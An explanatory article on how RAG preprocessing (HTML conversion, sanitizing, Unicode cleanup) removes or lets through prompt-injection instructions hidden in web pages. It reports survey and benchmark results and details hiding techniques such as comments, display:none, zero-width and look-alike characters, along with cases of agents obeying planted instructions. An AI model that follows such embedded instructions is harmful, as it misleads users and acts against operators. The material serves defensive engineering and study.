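# How RAG preprocessing and filtering remove, alter or block instructions hidden in web pages

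## What happens to a web page in a RAG system, and where instructions hide in it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model receives a question along with passages fetched from the web or another outside collection, and uses them to answer. This lets the model draw on information it didn't learn in training, such as this morning's news or a company's internal manuals, and point to the page an answer came from. Many AI search engines and browser assistants work this way.

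RAG also gives anyone who can publish or comment on a web page a way to put text in front of somebody else's model. That text can include an embedded instruction, a sentence directing the model to do something that neither the user nor the system's operator asked for. If the model follows the instruction once it has been retrieved, the result is an indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the system under attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on products available at the time. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

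A web page passes through a good deal of ordinary software before it reaches the model. This software strips markup, normalizes characters, splits the text into pieces and discards most of them. Engineers wrote most of it to save money and improve answers, with little thought of attackers. Even so, any of these steps can destroy or damage an embedded instruction, and some can also make the instruction easier for the model to read.

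### From page to answer

For example, a fictional museum lists its history, opening hours and ticket price of 12 euros on a web page, and a visitor asks an assistant what a ticket costs.

The system first fetches the page from the museum's server, which replies with an HTTP response. The response contains headers, which are short labelled lines for the receiving software (such as the file type and the date), and a body, which holds the page itself in HTML, the markup language of the web. A converter turns the HTML into plain text or something close to it, dropping menus, scripts and styling. The system then cleans the characters, since one visible letter can have several codes and some codes have no visible shape.

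A splitter cuts the cleaned text into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. Engineers usually measure chunks in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the pipeline as practitioners build it, advises cutting at sentence or section boundaries and letting neighbouring chunks overlap slightly to preserve context. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and the system stores these embeddings in an index. Embeddings are good at matching paraphrases, such as "admission fee" for "ticket price", and many systems also keep a keyword index, which is good at matching exact names and numbers.

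When the visitor's question arrives, the system embeds it too, scores the chunks by their closeness to it and passes on only the k closest (top-k retrieval), where k is a small number the operator sets. A reranker, a second model that reads the question and each retrieved chunk together, may reorder the chunks or drop some. The chunks may then go through a filter, which can be a detector that labels whether a text contains an embedded instruction, or a sanitizer that returns the text without the suspicious parts. Finally, the system joins the operator's instructions, the question and the remaining chunks into one prompt, and the model writes its answer.

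Few real systems have all these parts, and the order varies. An operator can, for instance, run a filter before indexing or not at all. There is also no single accepted way to divide up the pipeline. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use six stages, while Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, use eleven modules. The second scheme also marks two trust boundaries, which are more useful than its list of modules. Documents that an attacker may control cross the first boundary when they are brought in and stored, and retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. Conversion, cleaning and chunking happen between the two. An attacker has no direct access to these steps but can still influence them through the documents they process.

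Researchers have studied defences at the first boundary too little, given the number of attacks on it. Among the 135 works that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 attack papers plant content before retrieval, but only 4 defence papers mainly act at that point. The other 52 defence papers act later, on retrieval, on the retrieved text or on access to confidential data. Each paper counts once, under the first point at which it acts, so the tally leaves out some secondary work. Even so, because there are about ten attack papers for every defence paper at this boundary, evidence about the early steps often comes from very few measurements.

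### Pages indexed in advance and pages fetched live

Some systems fetch, convert, chunk and embed pages in bulk before anyone asks a question, then only search the index when a question arrives. In others, the assistant runs a web search after the user asks, opens a few results and passes them to the model, whole or in pieces. The Edge sidebar was an extreme case, with nothing left to retrieve because the user had already picked the page.

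Indexing pages in advance gives the defender time to check them. A check that takes a second per page is practical when it runs once in the background, but much less so while a visitor waits. The operator can also rescan the whole collection after learning of a new kind of attack. However, a bad page that gets into the index stays there and can turn up for every later user whose question matches it.

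A RAG index can retain an embedded instruction after it has disappeared from the live page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) surveyed instructions embedded in web pages, mainly using a crawl from October 2025, and rechecked many of the live pages in January 2026. In 1,583 of the 4,608 cases where the instruction had been in an ordinary HTML element, they could no longer find it. Some of those sites may have shown automated browsers a different page, but where the text had been removed, an index built in October would still contain it.

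Live fetching avoids stale copies, but the text goes from an untrusted server to the model within seconds, which leaves little time for slow checks. A site can also send a harmless version of a page to a known crawler and a different version to an AI agent, a practice called cloaking, so an earlier clean scan is weak evidence that what the agent receives is safe.

### Why a model can obey a web page

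Most software keeps commands and data apart, and where it doesn't, engineers can usually fix it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. David C explains that a language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives both requests as part of the same text.

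*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others. Every token in the prompt goes through this same mechanism, whether it came from the user or from a retrieved document. Operators do label retrieved text as outside material, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when that contradicts the label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

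*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless leftovers in retrieved text, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, that read like instructions even though no attacker planted them.

Models usually don't follow instructions in web pages. In the trials that accompanied the census, small models were the most susceptible, and they complied in 8% of runs on the page format where injection worked best. That is still far too often for a system that answers millions of questions or can spend money, which is why it is appealing to process the text before it reaches the model.

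A preprocessing step can do this in three ways, which published results do not always keep apart:

- *Removed.* The instruction is gone from the text that the system keeps. If the converter deletes a comment, no later step has to deal with it, whatever anyone asks.
- *Altered.* The instruction is still there in another form: reworded, say, or cut in two by a chunk boundary. The model may or may not follow what remains, so only a test can settle whether the change helped.
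- *Kept out of the prompt.* The instruction sits intact in the index, but this question did not bring it up, or a filter dropped its chunk this time. Another question may fetch it tomorrow.

Any of these could explain a fall in the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model follows the embedded instruction). A defender who assumes an instruction was deleted when it was only kept out of one prompt will trust the index too much.

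### What the census found

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts for 3,963 phrases that suggest an embedded instruction. They then checked the matches with a mixture of rules and manual review, and about half passed. They confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions on 11,722 pages.

The 1.2 billion URLs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and contained 12,075 of the instructions, on 9,676 pages. The researchers found the rest by searching for the phrases directly in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. So only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common the practice is, and they give a rate of roughly eight pages in a million. However, a RAG system doesn't sample the web at random, and an attacker can use search-engine optimisation to make a page more likely to be retrieved for the questions they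 want to target.

The part of a page that holds an embedded instruction is its carrier. The census by Khodayari and colleagues sorts carriers as follows.

| Carrier | What it is | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | A line sent ahead of the page, most often one named "X-AI" | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary HTML element | Text in a block, paragraph or link, whether or not styling hides it | 4,608 | 30% |
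| Structured data | A machine-readable description of the page, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comment | A developer's note in the HTML or in script code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | The page title and description tags | 221 | 1% |

About half the instructions are in headers, though the share is nearer 45% in Common Crawl alone. The researchers accepted every header match as genuine by rule, reasoning that such phrases have no other use in a header. That seems fair, but it means they did not inspect about half of the instructions they counted.

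Carriers other than ordinary HTML elements hold 10,779 instructions, or 70% of the total, and a browser does not render them on the page. The researchers loaded the live pages to check whether the 4,608 instructions in ordinary elements were visible. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by then. The census's headline figure, which combines both groups, is that 87% of the instructions are not visible to a human reader.

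Some cases use more than one hiding method, and the most common methods depend on how a browser renders the page. The text has poor contrast with its background in 2,397 cases, is covered by another element in 1,860, sits outside the visible window in 1,802 and is tiny in 1,358. Only 281 use the simplest method, a style rule such as display:none that tells the browser not to show the element. The contrast test counts any text with a ratio below 4.5, the accessibility guidelines' minimum for normal text, so some of this text may be faint but still legible, though this does not affect the 70% in unrendered channels.

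All these numbers are lower bounds, as the researchers say. A search for known phrases can miss instructions that are in other languages, worded in new ways or disguised, and a public crawl cannot detect cloaking.

### Who writes these instructions, and why

In the census, 78% of the instructions were in content that the site operator had put there, and the largest groups suggest irritation with AI crawlers more than an intent to steal. The researchers label 8,894 instructions as attempts to disrupt a system, nearly all of them requests for useless output such as random numbers. They label 4,093 as data-protection notices, such as a demand not to train on the page, and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, typically by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Attempts to manipulate a reputation account for 1,521, and attempts to steal data for 13. One instruction can carry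 several labels, so these figures do not add up to the total.

Some embedded instructions are not attacks. *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's post on its search of Common Crawl, describes site owners who ask AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. A filter that deletes every instruction will delete those requests, along with data-protection notices. The operator should decide whether an assistant honours such a notice, which is harder once the text is gone. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) similarly criticises existing defences for mostly either rejecting all instructions in outside data or trusting them all.

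The malicious minority appears to be growing. Google repeated its scan on successive versions of the archive and found a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. It describes most of the attempts as unsophisticated.

Some hidden instructions are serious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that placed instructions off-screen or in structured data. One site posed as the documentation of a software library and told coding agents to buy a three-dollar licence key. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 different models, 4 of them paid.

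### Six instructions on one page

Now suppose somebody has tampered with the museum's page. The visible text still gives the ticket price as 12 euros, but the page also contains six instructions for AI systems to tell visitors that entry is free. The instructions cause no harm beyond a wrong answer, and they differ only in the part of the page that carries them or in the characters used to write them.

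- **A** is in an HTTP header, outside the page proper.
- **B** is in an HTML comment, which browsers ignore.
- **C** is in a block with the style rule display:none. The text is in the HTML, but the browser does not show it.
- **D** consists entirely of invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code. A person sees nothing, while a program receives a string of codes.
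- **E** is visible and looks normal, but has zero-width characters inside its words. These take up no space on the screen, yet a program searching for the word "free" may not find it.
- **F** is a plain visible sentence of 40 tokens, in the same type as the text around it.

The six examples don't reflect how common each type is on the web. Headers like A are the most common carrier in the census, and visible sentences like F are rare. The census has no count for D or E, because a search for ordinary phrases can easily miss text that invisible characters spell out or break up.

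## Turning HTML into text

The museum's page reaches the system as an HTML file, in which the ticket price may be a few words among thousands of characters of markup, scripts and menus. A language model can read the raw file, but the operator pays for every token, and the clutter makes passages harder to find. Most pipelines therefore first convert the page into something shorter.

Conversion tools differ in which parts of a page they extract as text. Some read only the HTML file, while others load the page in a browser and extract text from the result. One tool can discard a hidden instruction along with the markup while another keeps it as ordinary text, so the choice of converter affects security.

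### Stripping the tags

The simplest method is to delete the markup and keep the text between the tags. A common Python library for this is Beautiful Soup, which parses HTML into a tree of elements and strings. Its documentation gives the function get_text() as the way to extract all the text from a page. The function collects the strings in the tree and joins them.

By default, get_text() returns only ordinary strings and CDATA, a type of literal text block that is rare on web pages, according to a comment in the project's bug tracker on Launchpad. It skips HTML comments because they have their own string type. Leonard Richardson (2021), the library's developer, notes that since version 4.9.0 the function has also left out the contents of script, style and template elements when it extracts a page's text. Structured data for search engines is normally inside a script element, so current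 versions discard it, but much older ones may still include it.

Alt text (the description of an image), ARIA labels (descriptions for screen readers) and the page's meta description are attributes written inside tags, so stripping the tags removes them. HTTP headers don't normally reach the converter, because the program that fetches the page passes on only the body. Tag stripping would therefore have dropped most of the instructions in the census without anyone having to recognise them.

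Instruction C stays in the extracted text because Beautiful Soup does not apply CSS, the language that describes how elements should look. The instruction is hidden only by a CSS rule, display:none, so Beautiful Soup returns it along with the paragraph on opening hours. White text on a white background and text one pixel high also remain for this reason.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants and having his own system read it. The text extraction removed the instructions in an HTML comment and an image's alt text. It kept the other four, which were in a display:none block, white-on-white text, a one-pixel element and a visible note. The assistants recognised and ignored all four. The test covered only one page and one system, and Saxton doesn't name the extractors, but the result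 is what one would expect from tools that don't apply CSS.

On the museum's page, tag stripping removes A and B and keeps the other four. C then looks like the rest of the page's text, because nothing in the output shows that it was hidden.

### Extractors that look for the main content

Trafilatura, Readability and Resiliparse can also try to separate the article from the navigation, cookie notices and footers around it. They use signals such as text length, the proportion of links and the names of surrounding elements to estimate which blocks matter. This often makes the text much better for retrieval.

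Any protection that text extraction gives is accidental. An extractor may discard an instruction in a footer for the same reason that it discards a copyright notice, but keep the same instruction in the middle of an article. Some extractors also drop elements whose own tag contains an obvious hiding style, which would remove C. But they don't render the page, so they miss text hidden by a rule in a separate stylesheet.

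User comments are a difficult case because strangers write them, but they are often worth keeping. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often comments get through the extractor Resiliparse. The researchers replaced comments on archived web pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extractor. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

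The researchers were studying the data used to train language models, and they planted questions and answers rather than commands. This difference should have little effect on extraction, which doesn't depend on what a sentence asks for. Their pipeline then filtered the extracted comments by length, repetition, language and quality, and only 5.5% passed. This second reduction probably doesn't apply to a RAG system, because the filters are designed to select whole documents for training, and there is little reason to run them on a page just opened to answer a question. The filters also weren't singling out the planted text, since only 7.2% of the original comments passed.

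Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors could treat comment regions separately, either deleting them or filtering them more strictly. Deleting comments would remove little useful content from a news site, but the replies on a technical forum are usually the reason for fetching the page.

Markdown converters keep more of the page's layout than tag stripping does. They mark headings, lists, tables and links with symbols such as asterisks, brackets and hash signs, which take fewer tokens than HTML tags and still show the model how the page is organised. Most hidden instructions are kept or removed just as they are under tag stripping. Images are an exception because Markdown's image notation includes alt text, so an instruction there that Beautiful Soup would have dropped with the image tag can end up in the converted page.

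### Rendering the page first

A system can instead load the page in a headless browser (one without a window), which runs the scripts and applies the styles. The system then extracts the visible text. This removes C because the browser does not display that block.

A browser's ordinary text function leaves out elements that the browser doesn't display, but it includes text that is transparent, tiny, outside the window or the same colour as the background. The function treats this text as visible because it has a place in the page's layout, even though nobody can read it. These ways of hiding text are more common on the web than display:none, so a pipeline that relies on this function alone will let through much of the hidden text it was supposed to exclude.

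Catching the rest requires explicit checks. For their census, Khodayari and colleagues gave every page 30 seconds to finish loading, then inspected the size, position, contrast and overlap of each matching element. This process is practical only for pages indexed in advance.

Removing hidden text also removes some legitimate text. Many sites use display:none to hide content, such as FAQ answers or winter opening hours in a separate tab, until the reader clicks. A converter that keeps only the text visible when the page loads will lose this content.

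Rendering can also add text from outsiders. Graf and colleagues compared pages as the server sent them with the same kind of pages after a browser had run their scripts. The unrendered HTML had only empty slots for adverts, which rendering filled with the adverts, including their wording. A system that works from the original HTML therefore avoids instructions in adverts of this kind, while one that renders the page may take them in.

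Some browser assistants use an accessibility-tree snapshot, a version of the structured description that browsers prepare for screen readers. It lists each element's role and name, such as a button called "Buy tickets", which gives a model a compact list of things it can act on. The snapshot normally omits display:none blocks. However, it includes alt text and ARIA labels because they supply element names, and both can carry hidden instructions that tag stripping would remove. It usually includes off-screen text too, because web designers use such text to give blind visitors explanations that sighted visitors don't need.

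Finally, a system can take a screenshot and have a vision model read it. Comments, headers, attributes and undisplayed blocks don't appear in the screenshot, so A, B and C are absent. D is also absent because its instruction is made of invisible characters. E, however, becomes easier to read, because its zero-width characters don't show and the model receives the sentence without them.

A model may also read text in a screenshot that people would overlook. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested this on systems that inspect suspected phishing pages, which are fake login pages used to steal passwords. Four models were given screenshots containing text in nearly the same colour as the background. When the task was to decide whether a page asked for login details, the text altered or spoiled 20% of GPT-5's answers, 25% of Llama 4 Maverick's and 2.5% of Gemma 3's. When the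 task was to name the brand on the page, the rates were between 2.5% and 12.5%.

Each of these percentages is based on 40 screenshots, so 2.5% is a single case. In a larger test, where the models received HTML as well as a screenshot, Koide and colleagues found that instructions in undisplayed parts of the HTML generally worked better than those in the screenshot. Models with better vision were also more likely to read the low-contrast text, so screenshots may protect less against it as vision models improve.

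### Which carriers survive

The table below shows how each conversion route handles each carrier. The tag-stripping column describes current versions of Beautiful Soup, based on its documentation and its developer's notes. The other columns are based on what each type of tool is designed to do. "Varies" means the result depends on the tool or its settings.

| Carrier | Tag stripping | Main-content extractor | Markdown converter | Browser's visible text | Accessibility snapshot | Screenshot |
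|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header or HTML comment | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Structured data or meta description | dropped | varies | varies | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Alt text | dropped | varies | kept | dropped | kept | dropped |
| ARIA label | dropped | varies | dropped | dropped | kept | dropped |
| Block with display:none | kept | varies | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
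| Tiny, transparent, off-screen or background-coloured text | kept | varies | kept | kept | kept | varies |
| Invisible characters | kept | varies | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Plain visible text | kept | varies | kept | kept | kept | kept |

A converter's output depends on its version and settings, so an operator should test the one actually in use. One way is to make a page with a different harmless word in each carrier, run it through the pipeline and see which words come out. The test is worth repeating after upgrades, since they can change the output, as Beautiful Soup 4.9.0 did.

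### Does the format affect whether the model obeys?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the format of a page affects what a model does with an instruction that gets through. They took 100 differently worded instructions from their census, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

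| What the model received | Instruction followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, made with Beautiful Soup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page from a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Each format had 1,300 runs, so the models followed instructions about 50 times in plain text, 14 times each in HTML and snapshots, and 3 times in raw responses. Small models account for much of the difference. They followed instructions in 8% of plain-text runs, the rate already mentioned, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

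The researchers' explanation is that flattening a page removes the signs that the text was hidden. In HTML, the model can read the comment markers around the instruction or the styling that hides it, and may infer that the instruction isn't part of the article. In plain text, the same sentence looks like something the museum wrote for its visitors.

This is plausible, but failed runs complicate it. A page's HTML can be many times longer than its text, and the input was too long for the model in a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones. A model can't follow a hidden instruction in a run that fails. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, so length failures don't explain the whole gap. This correction is imperfect, though, because small models were both the most sensitive to long inputs and the most likely to obey.

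Snapshots give a fairer comparison with plain text because few of those runs failed, and models still followed the instruction only 1.1% of the time. But snapshots may have left out some hidden instructions. In those runs, the model would have ignored the instruction because it never received it, rather than because it detected a warning sign.

A similar doubt applies to the plain-text runs, but in the opposite direction. Only the raw response included HTTP headers, and Beautiful Soup drops comments, so any instruction in either place was missing from the plain text. The study doesn't state how many of the 100 instructions were in headers, comments or attributes. If 30 were, for example, models would have followed 5.6% of the instructions that reached them, rather than 3.9%. Plain text is therefore probably more dangerous than the table suggests, but this experiment can't show how much more,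 because that would take a test with the same instruction in the same place, with and without the markup around it.

The closed-source models pointed out an instruction in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for instance by warning about the page while giving the requested output.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested whether hidden instructions affect how models summarize web pages. They made about 140 pages with an instruction hidden by one of eight methods, along with a clean copy of each. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 29% of the pages and Gemma 9B on 16%. One of the resulting summaries was in the voice of a pirate. The models followed instructions hidden in meta tags, comments, transparent blocks and,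 twice, hidden scripts. They never followed instructions in display:none blocks, alt text, ARIA labels or encoded attributes.

Both models received the full HTML and the visible text together, so the results don't rank the carriers or show which conversion route would have been safer. A transparent block would normally appear in both inputs, and a comment only in the HTML. The results do show that sending a model the markup does not in itself protect it, because comments and meta tags would normally reach it only through the HTML.

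Stripping tags deletes many carriers of hidden instructions, but it also deletes the information, such as styles, needed to recognise the hidden text that remains. A pipeline should therefore look for hidden elements and delete or label them before it strips the tags.

### Sanitizing the HTML

An HTML sanitizer is a program that removes unwanted elements and attributes from a page and returns the rest as HTML. Developers have used sanitizers for years to stop cross-site scripting, an attack in which somebody posts a comment containing code that runs in other visitors' browsers. A sanitizer reused in a RAG pipeline can miss text that is dangerous to a language model, because such text is usually harmless to a browser.

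DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer, removes code that would run when an image fails to load but keeps the image, as examples in its documentation show. The documentation also says that DOMPurify allows CSS by default, so both the text of C and the style rule that hides it would pass. Its configuration notes list ARIA attributes as allowed by default, and a copy of its code on the help site of the security company Trend Micro includes "hidden" and "style" in its list of attributes. This isn't a fault in DOMPurify, because a hidden paragraph can't run code.

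Browsers now have a built-in sanitizer with different defaults. According to MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration*, it removes comments and custom data attributes as well as dangerous code, but its removeUnsafe() setting removes only the code. "We sanitize the HTML" in a security review may therefore mean several things, and the operator has to check which carriers of hidden instructions their configuration deletes.

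Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured the effect of a sanitizer that targets hidden text. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, takes pages through a RAG pipeline from conversion to the final answer. It contains 6,200 social-media-style pages with five carriers: hidden spans (1,330 pages), text that CSS moves off-screen (1,280), alt text (1,280), ARIA labels (980) and zero-width characters (1,330). They class about half the pages as visible variants and half as hidden or off-screen.

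The pipeline retrieved five chunks for each question by default, using either keywords or embeddings, and the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in them. The researchers compared an undefended pipeline with one that sanitized the HTML and one that normalized characters, mainly by removing invisible ones and converting variants to standard forms. A final configuration did both and required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. The table gives the attack success rates. Its last two rows come from a separate test on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums.

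| Carrier or test | No defence | Sanitized | Normalized | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of the five | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |
| Real pages, original instructions | 22.7% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.3% |
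| Real pages, adapted instructions | 28.9% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 5.4% |

Sanitization reduced the success rate by roughly 60% to 67% for instructions in hidden spans, off-screen text and alt text. It did almost nothing about zero-width characters, which are part of the text rather than the markup. Normalization worked against zero-width characters but did almost nothing about the other three, so a pipeline needs both steps.

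Neither sanitization nor normalization alone explains the final column, which also includes the citation rule. Guo and Wei give no attack success rates for the two steps together without that rule. Taking the lower of the two steps' figures for each carrier gives an average of about 10%, which suggests that the citation rule accounts for a good part of the drop from there to 4.7%. The 4.7% therefore doesn't measure the effect of HTML cleanup alone.

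After a sanitizer removed hidden text, 12.3% of the attacks in hidden spans still worked. The visible variants may be part of the reason, since the sanitizer is meant to preserve visible text. If so, it may have caught most of the text it was designed to remove, though the exact share can't be determined from the benchmark.

The paper also names DOMPurify as its sanitizer without giving the configuration. The near-zero effect on ARIA labels fits DOMPurify's defaults, but the large effect on hidden spans and off-screen text does not, because the defaults would leave both in place. Zero-width characters are outside the sanitizer's scope. Guo and Wei must have added their own rules, so an operator who installs DOMPurify without changes shouldn't expect the same results.

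Two of the carriers, alt text and ARIA labels, can reach a model only if the pipeline keeps those attributes when it converts the HTML, as the benchmark's pipeline evidently does. In a system that strips tags with Beautiful Soup, the success rate for both should be close to zero even without a sanitizer.

Sanitizing and normalizing pages reduced answer quality slightly. On clean pages, the two steps together lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.462 to 0.450. This measure gives each query a score of 1 if the first relevant result is at the top, a half if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. The cleaning also reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of planted pages on the search ranking.

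Sanitization added 31 milliseconds to a typical response, which already took about one second, and 154 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, where a response already took about two seconds. Normalization added 5 milliseconds to a typical response and 10 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. A system that works from the HTML can therefore run both while the user waits, but the 30-second browser check in the census is too slow for that.

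The benchmark's ranking of defences is more likely to apply to current systems than its absolute attack success rates. The ranking stayed the same across all four models and the different retrievers. The models were Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, all old by 2026 and most of them small, so a 25% success rate without defences is weak evidence of how a current commercial assistant would perform.

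The figures for the scoring check are also inconsistent. A program decided whether each answer had followed the instruction, and three people checked its decisions on reportedly 1,200 answers, but the breakdown of right and wrong decisions adds up to 1,400. The reported precision (0.92) and recall (0.89) agree with the breakdown, so the discrepancy is probably a misprint or a mix-up between two samples. When people scored a portion of the results without the program, the average success rate changed by at most 0.8 percentage points and the ranking of the defences stayed the same.

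Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that succeeded despite the defences. In 31% of them, invisible or lookalike characters had survived inside blocks of program code, where normalization can miss them. In another 20%, the user's question resembled the task in the instruction, so following the instruction looked much like answering the question. The other 49% were commands in the visible body text, like Instruction F on the museum's page. Instruction F has no hiding style, comment marker or odd attribute, so a program that decides what to delete by markup cannot distinguish it from ordinary text such as the ticket price.

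## Cleaning up characters

Two of the museum's instructions that get through tag stripping depend on characters rather than markup. D is written entirely in invisible characters, and E has zero-width characters inside its words.

Folding variant letters into ordinary ones, deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alikes from other alphabets are separate procedures, and a pipeline that runs only one of them leaves the other problems in place. Engineers often use "normalization" for any repair to a text's code points (the numbers that Unicode gives to characters), so the word can refer to any of the three.

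### What Unicode normalization changes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normalization forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC converts different encodings of the same character into a single one. For example, "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and NFC turns the second into the first. The text should look the same afterwards.

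NFKC also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants with their ordinary forms. A full-width "f", a wide form used in East Asian typesetting, becomes an ordinary "f". The single-character "fi" ligature becomes two letters, and mathematical bold and script letters become plain ones. A keyword search can then find an instruction written in these characters.

However, NFKC doesn't remove zero-width characters. It also keeps tag characters, which mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation but which almost no font displays, so they can spell out an invisible sentence. It keeps variation selectors, which are invisible codes that choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a plain or a coloured emoji. It also keeps Cyrillic letters that look Latin, because a Cyrillic "а" isn't a variant of the Latin one.

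Guo and Wei say that their benchmark normalizes text by applying NFKC and stripping control characters, but elsewhere they say that NFKC itself removes zero-width characters. An operator who relies on the second description and applies only NFKC will get no protection against E.

### Deleting invisible characters

Unicode gives the default-ignorable property to characters that normally have no visible shape of their own, so that programs that don't support them can skip them when displaying text. Zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors all have this property, and a cleaner can delete every character that has it.

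Some cleaners instead delete Unicode's "Format" category, which is a different set. It includes a few characters that are always visible, such as the Arabic year sign, as the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains, and it doesn't include variation selectors. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 code points in the Format and Control categories had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, but cautions that the result may differ in other programs.

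The default-ignorable set also includes the 12 bidirectional controls, which help to lay out pages that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. These can make letters appear in a different order from their stored order, so a person checking a page may read something different from what the model receives. Most of them work in pairs, and deleting only one of a pair can disturb the layout of the surrounding text. Deleting both doesn't change the stored words, but a quotation shown to the user may appear in the wrong order.

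### Replacing look-alikes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) provides a table that maps each look-alike character to a standard character it resembles. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

Suppose the museum's page contains the word "free" written with a full-width "f", a zero-width space in the middle and a Cyrillic "е". The word goes through the three procedures as follows.

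| Stage | What the computer stores | Does a search for "free" match? |
|---|---|---|
| As fetched | full-width f, r, zero-width space, Cyrillic е, e | No |
| After NFKC | f, r, zero-width space, Cyrillic е, e | No |
| After deleting default-ignorable characters | f, r, Cyrillic е, e | No |
| After the look-alike table | f, r, e, e | Yes |

The standard's procedure separates letters from their accents, deletes default-ignorable characters, applies the table and separates accents again. The result is called a skeleton. Two strings that look alike should have the same skeleton, so a program can detect lookalikes by comparing skeletons.

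The Consortium designed skeletons for comparison, not reading. The table turns the digit 1 into a lower-case "l", for example, so the museum's ticket price would become "l2 euros". A pipeline should therefore make the skeleton from a copy of the text and give the model the original. A rule that searches the skeleton for keywords must convert them the same way, or a keyword containing a 1 will never match.

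A gentler method replaces look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а". This leaves ordinary Russian text unchanged, but it misses words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, as "scope" can be. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that checking for those words too would flag many legitimate ones.

### Why cleaning has to come before detection

Deleting invisible characters has opposite effects on D and E. D disappears because it consisted only of those characters. E turns back into a plain sentence, as readable as F, telling AI systems that entry is free. If no detector runs afterwards, cleaning may make E easier for the model to follow.

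If the detector runs before the cleaner, it searches for suspicious wording, finds only broken words and lets the passage through. The cleaner then joins the words up. Ordinary software has the same weakness. A gateway may block the word "delete" but allow it with a stray character in the middle, which a program behind the gateway may then remove. The Unicode Consortium recommends replacing noncharacters, which are code points reserved for a program's internal use, with a visible substitute because deleting them can create security problems.

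So cleaning should come before detection, and any later step that changes characters should be followed by another check. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses this order in a program that prepares CVs for an AI recruiter. The program deletes format characters, replaces look-alike characters, and then searches for phrases typical of instructions.

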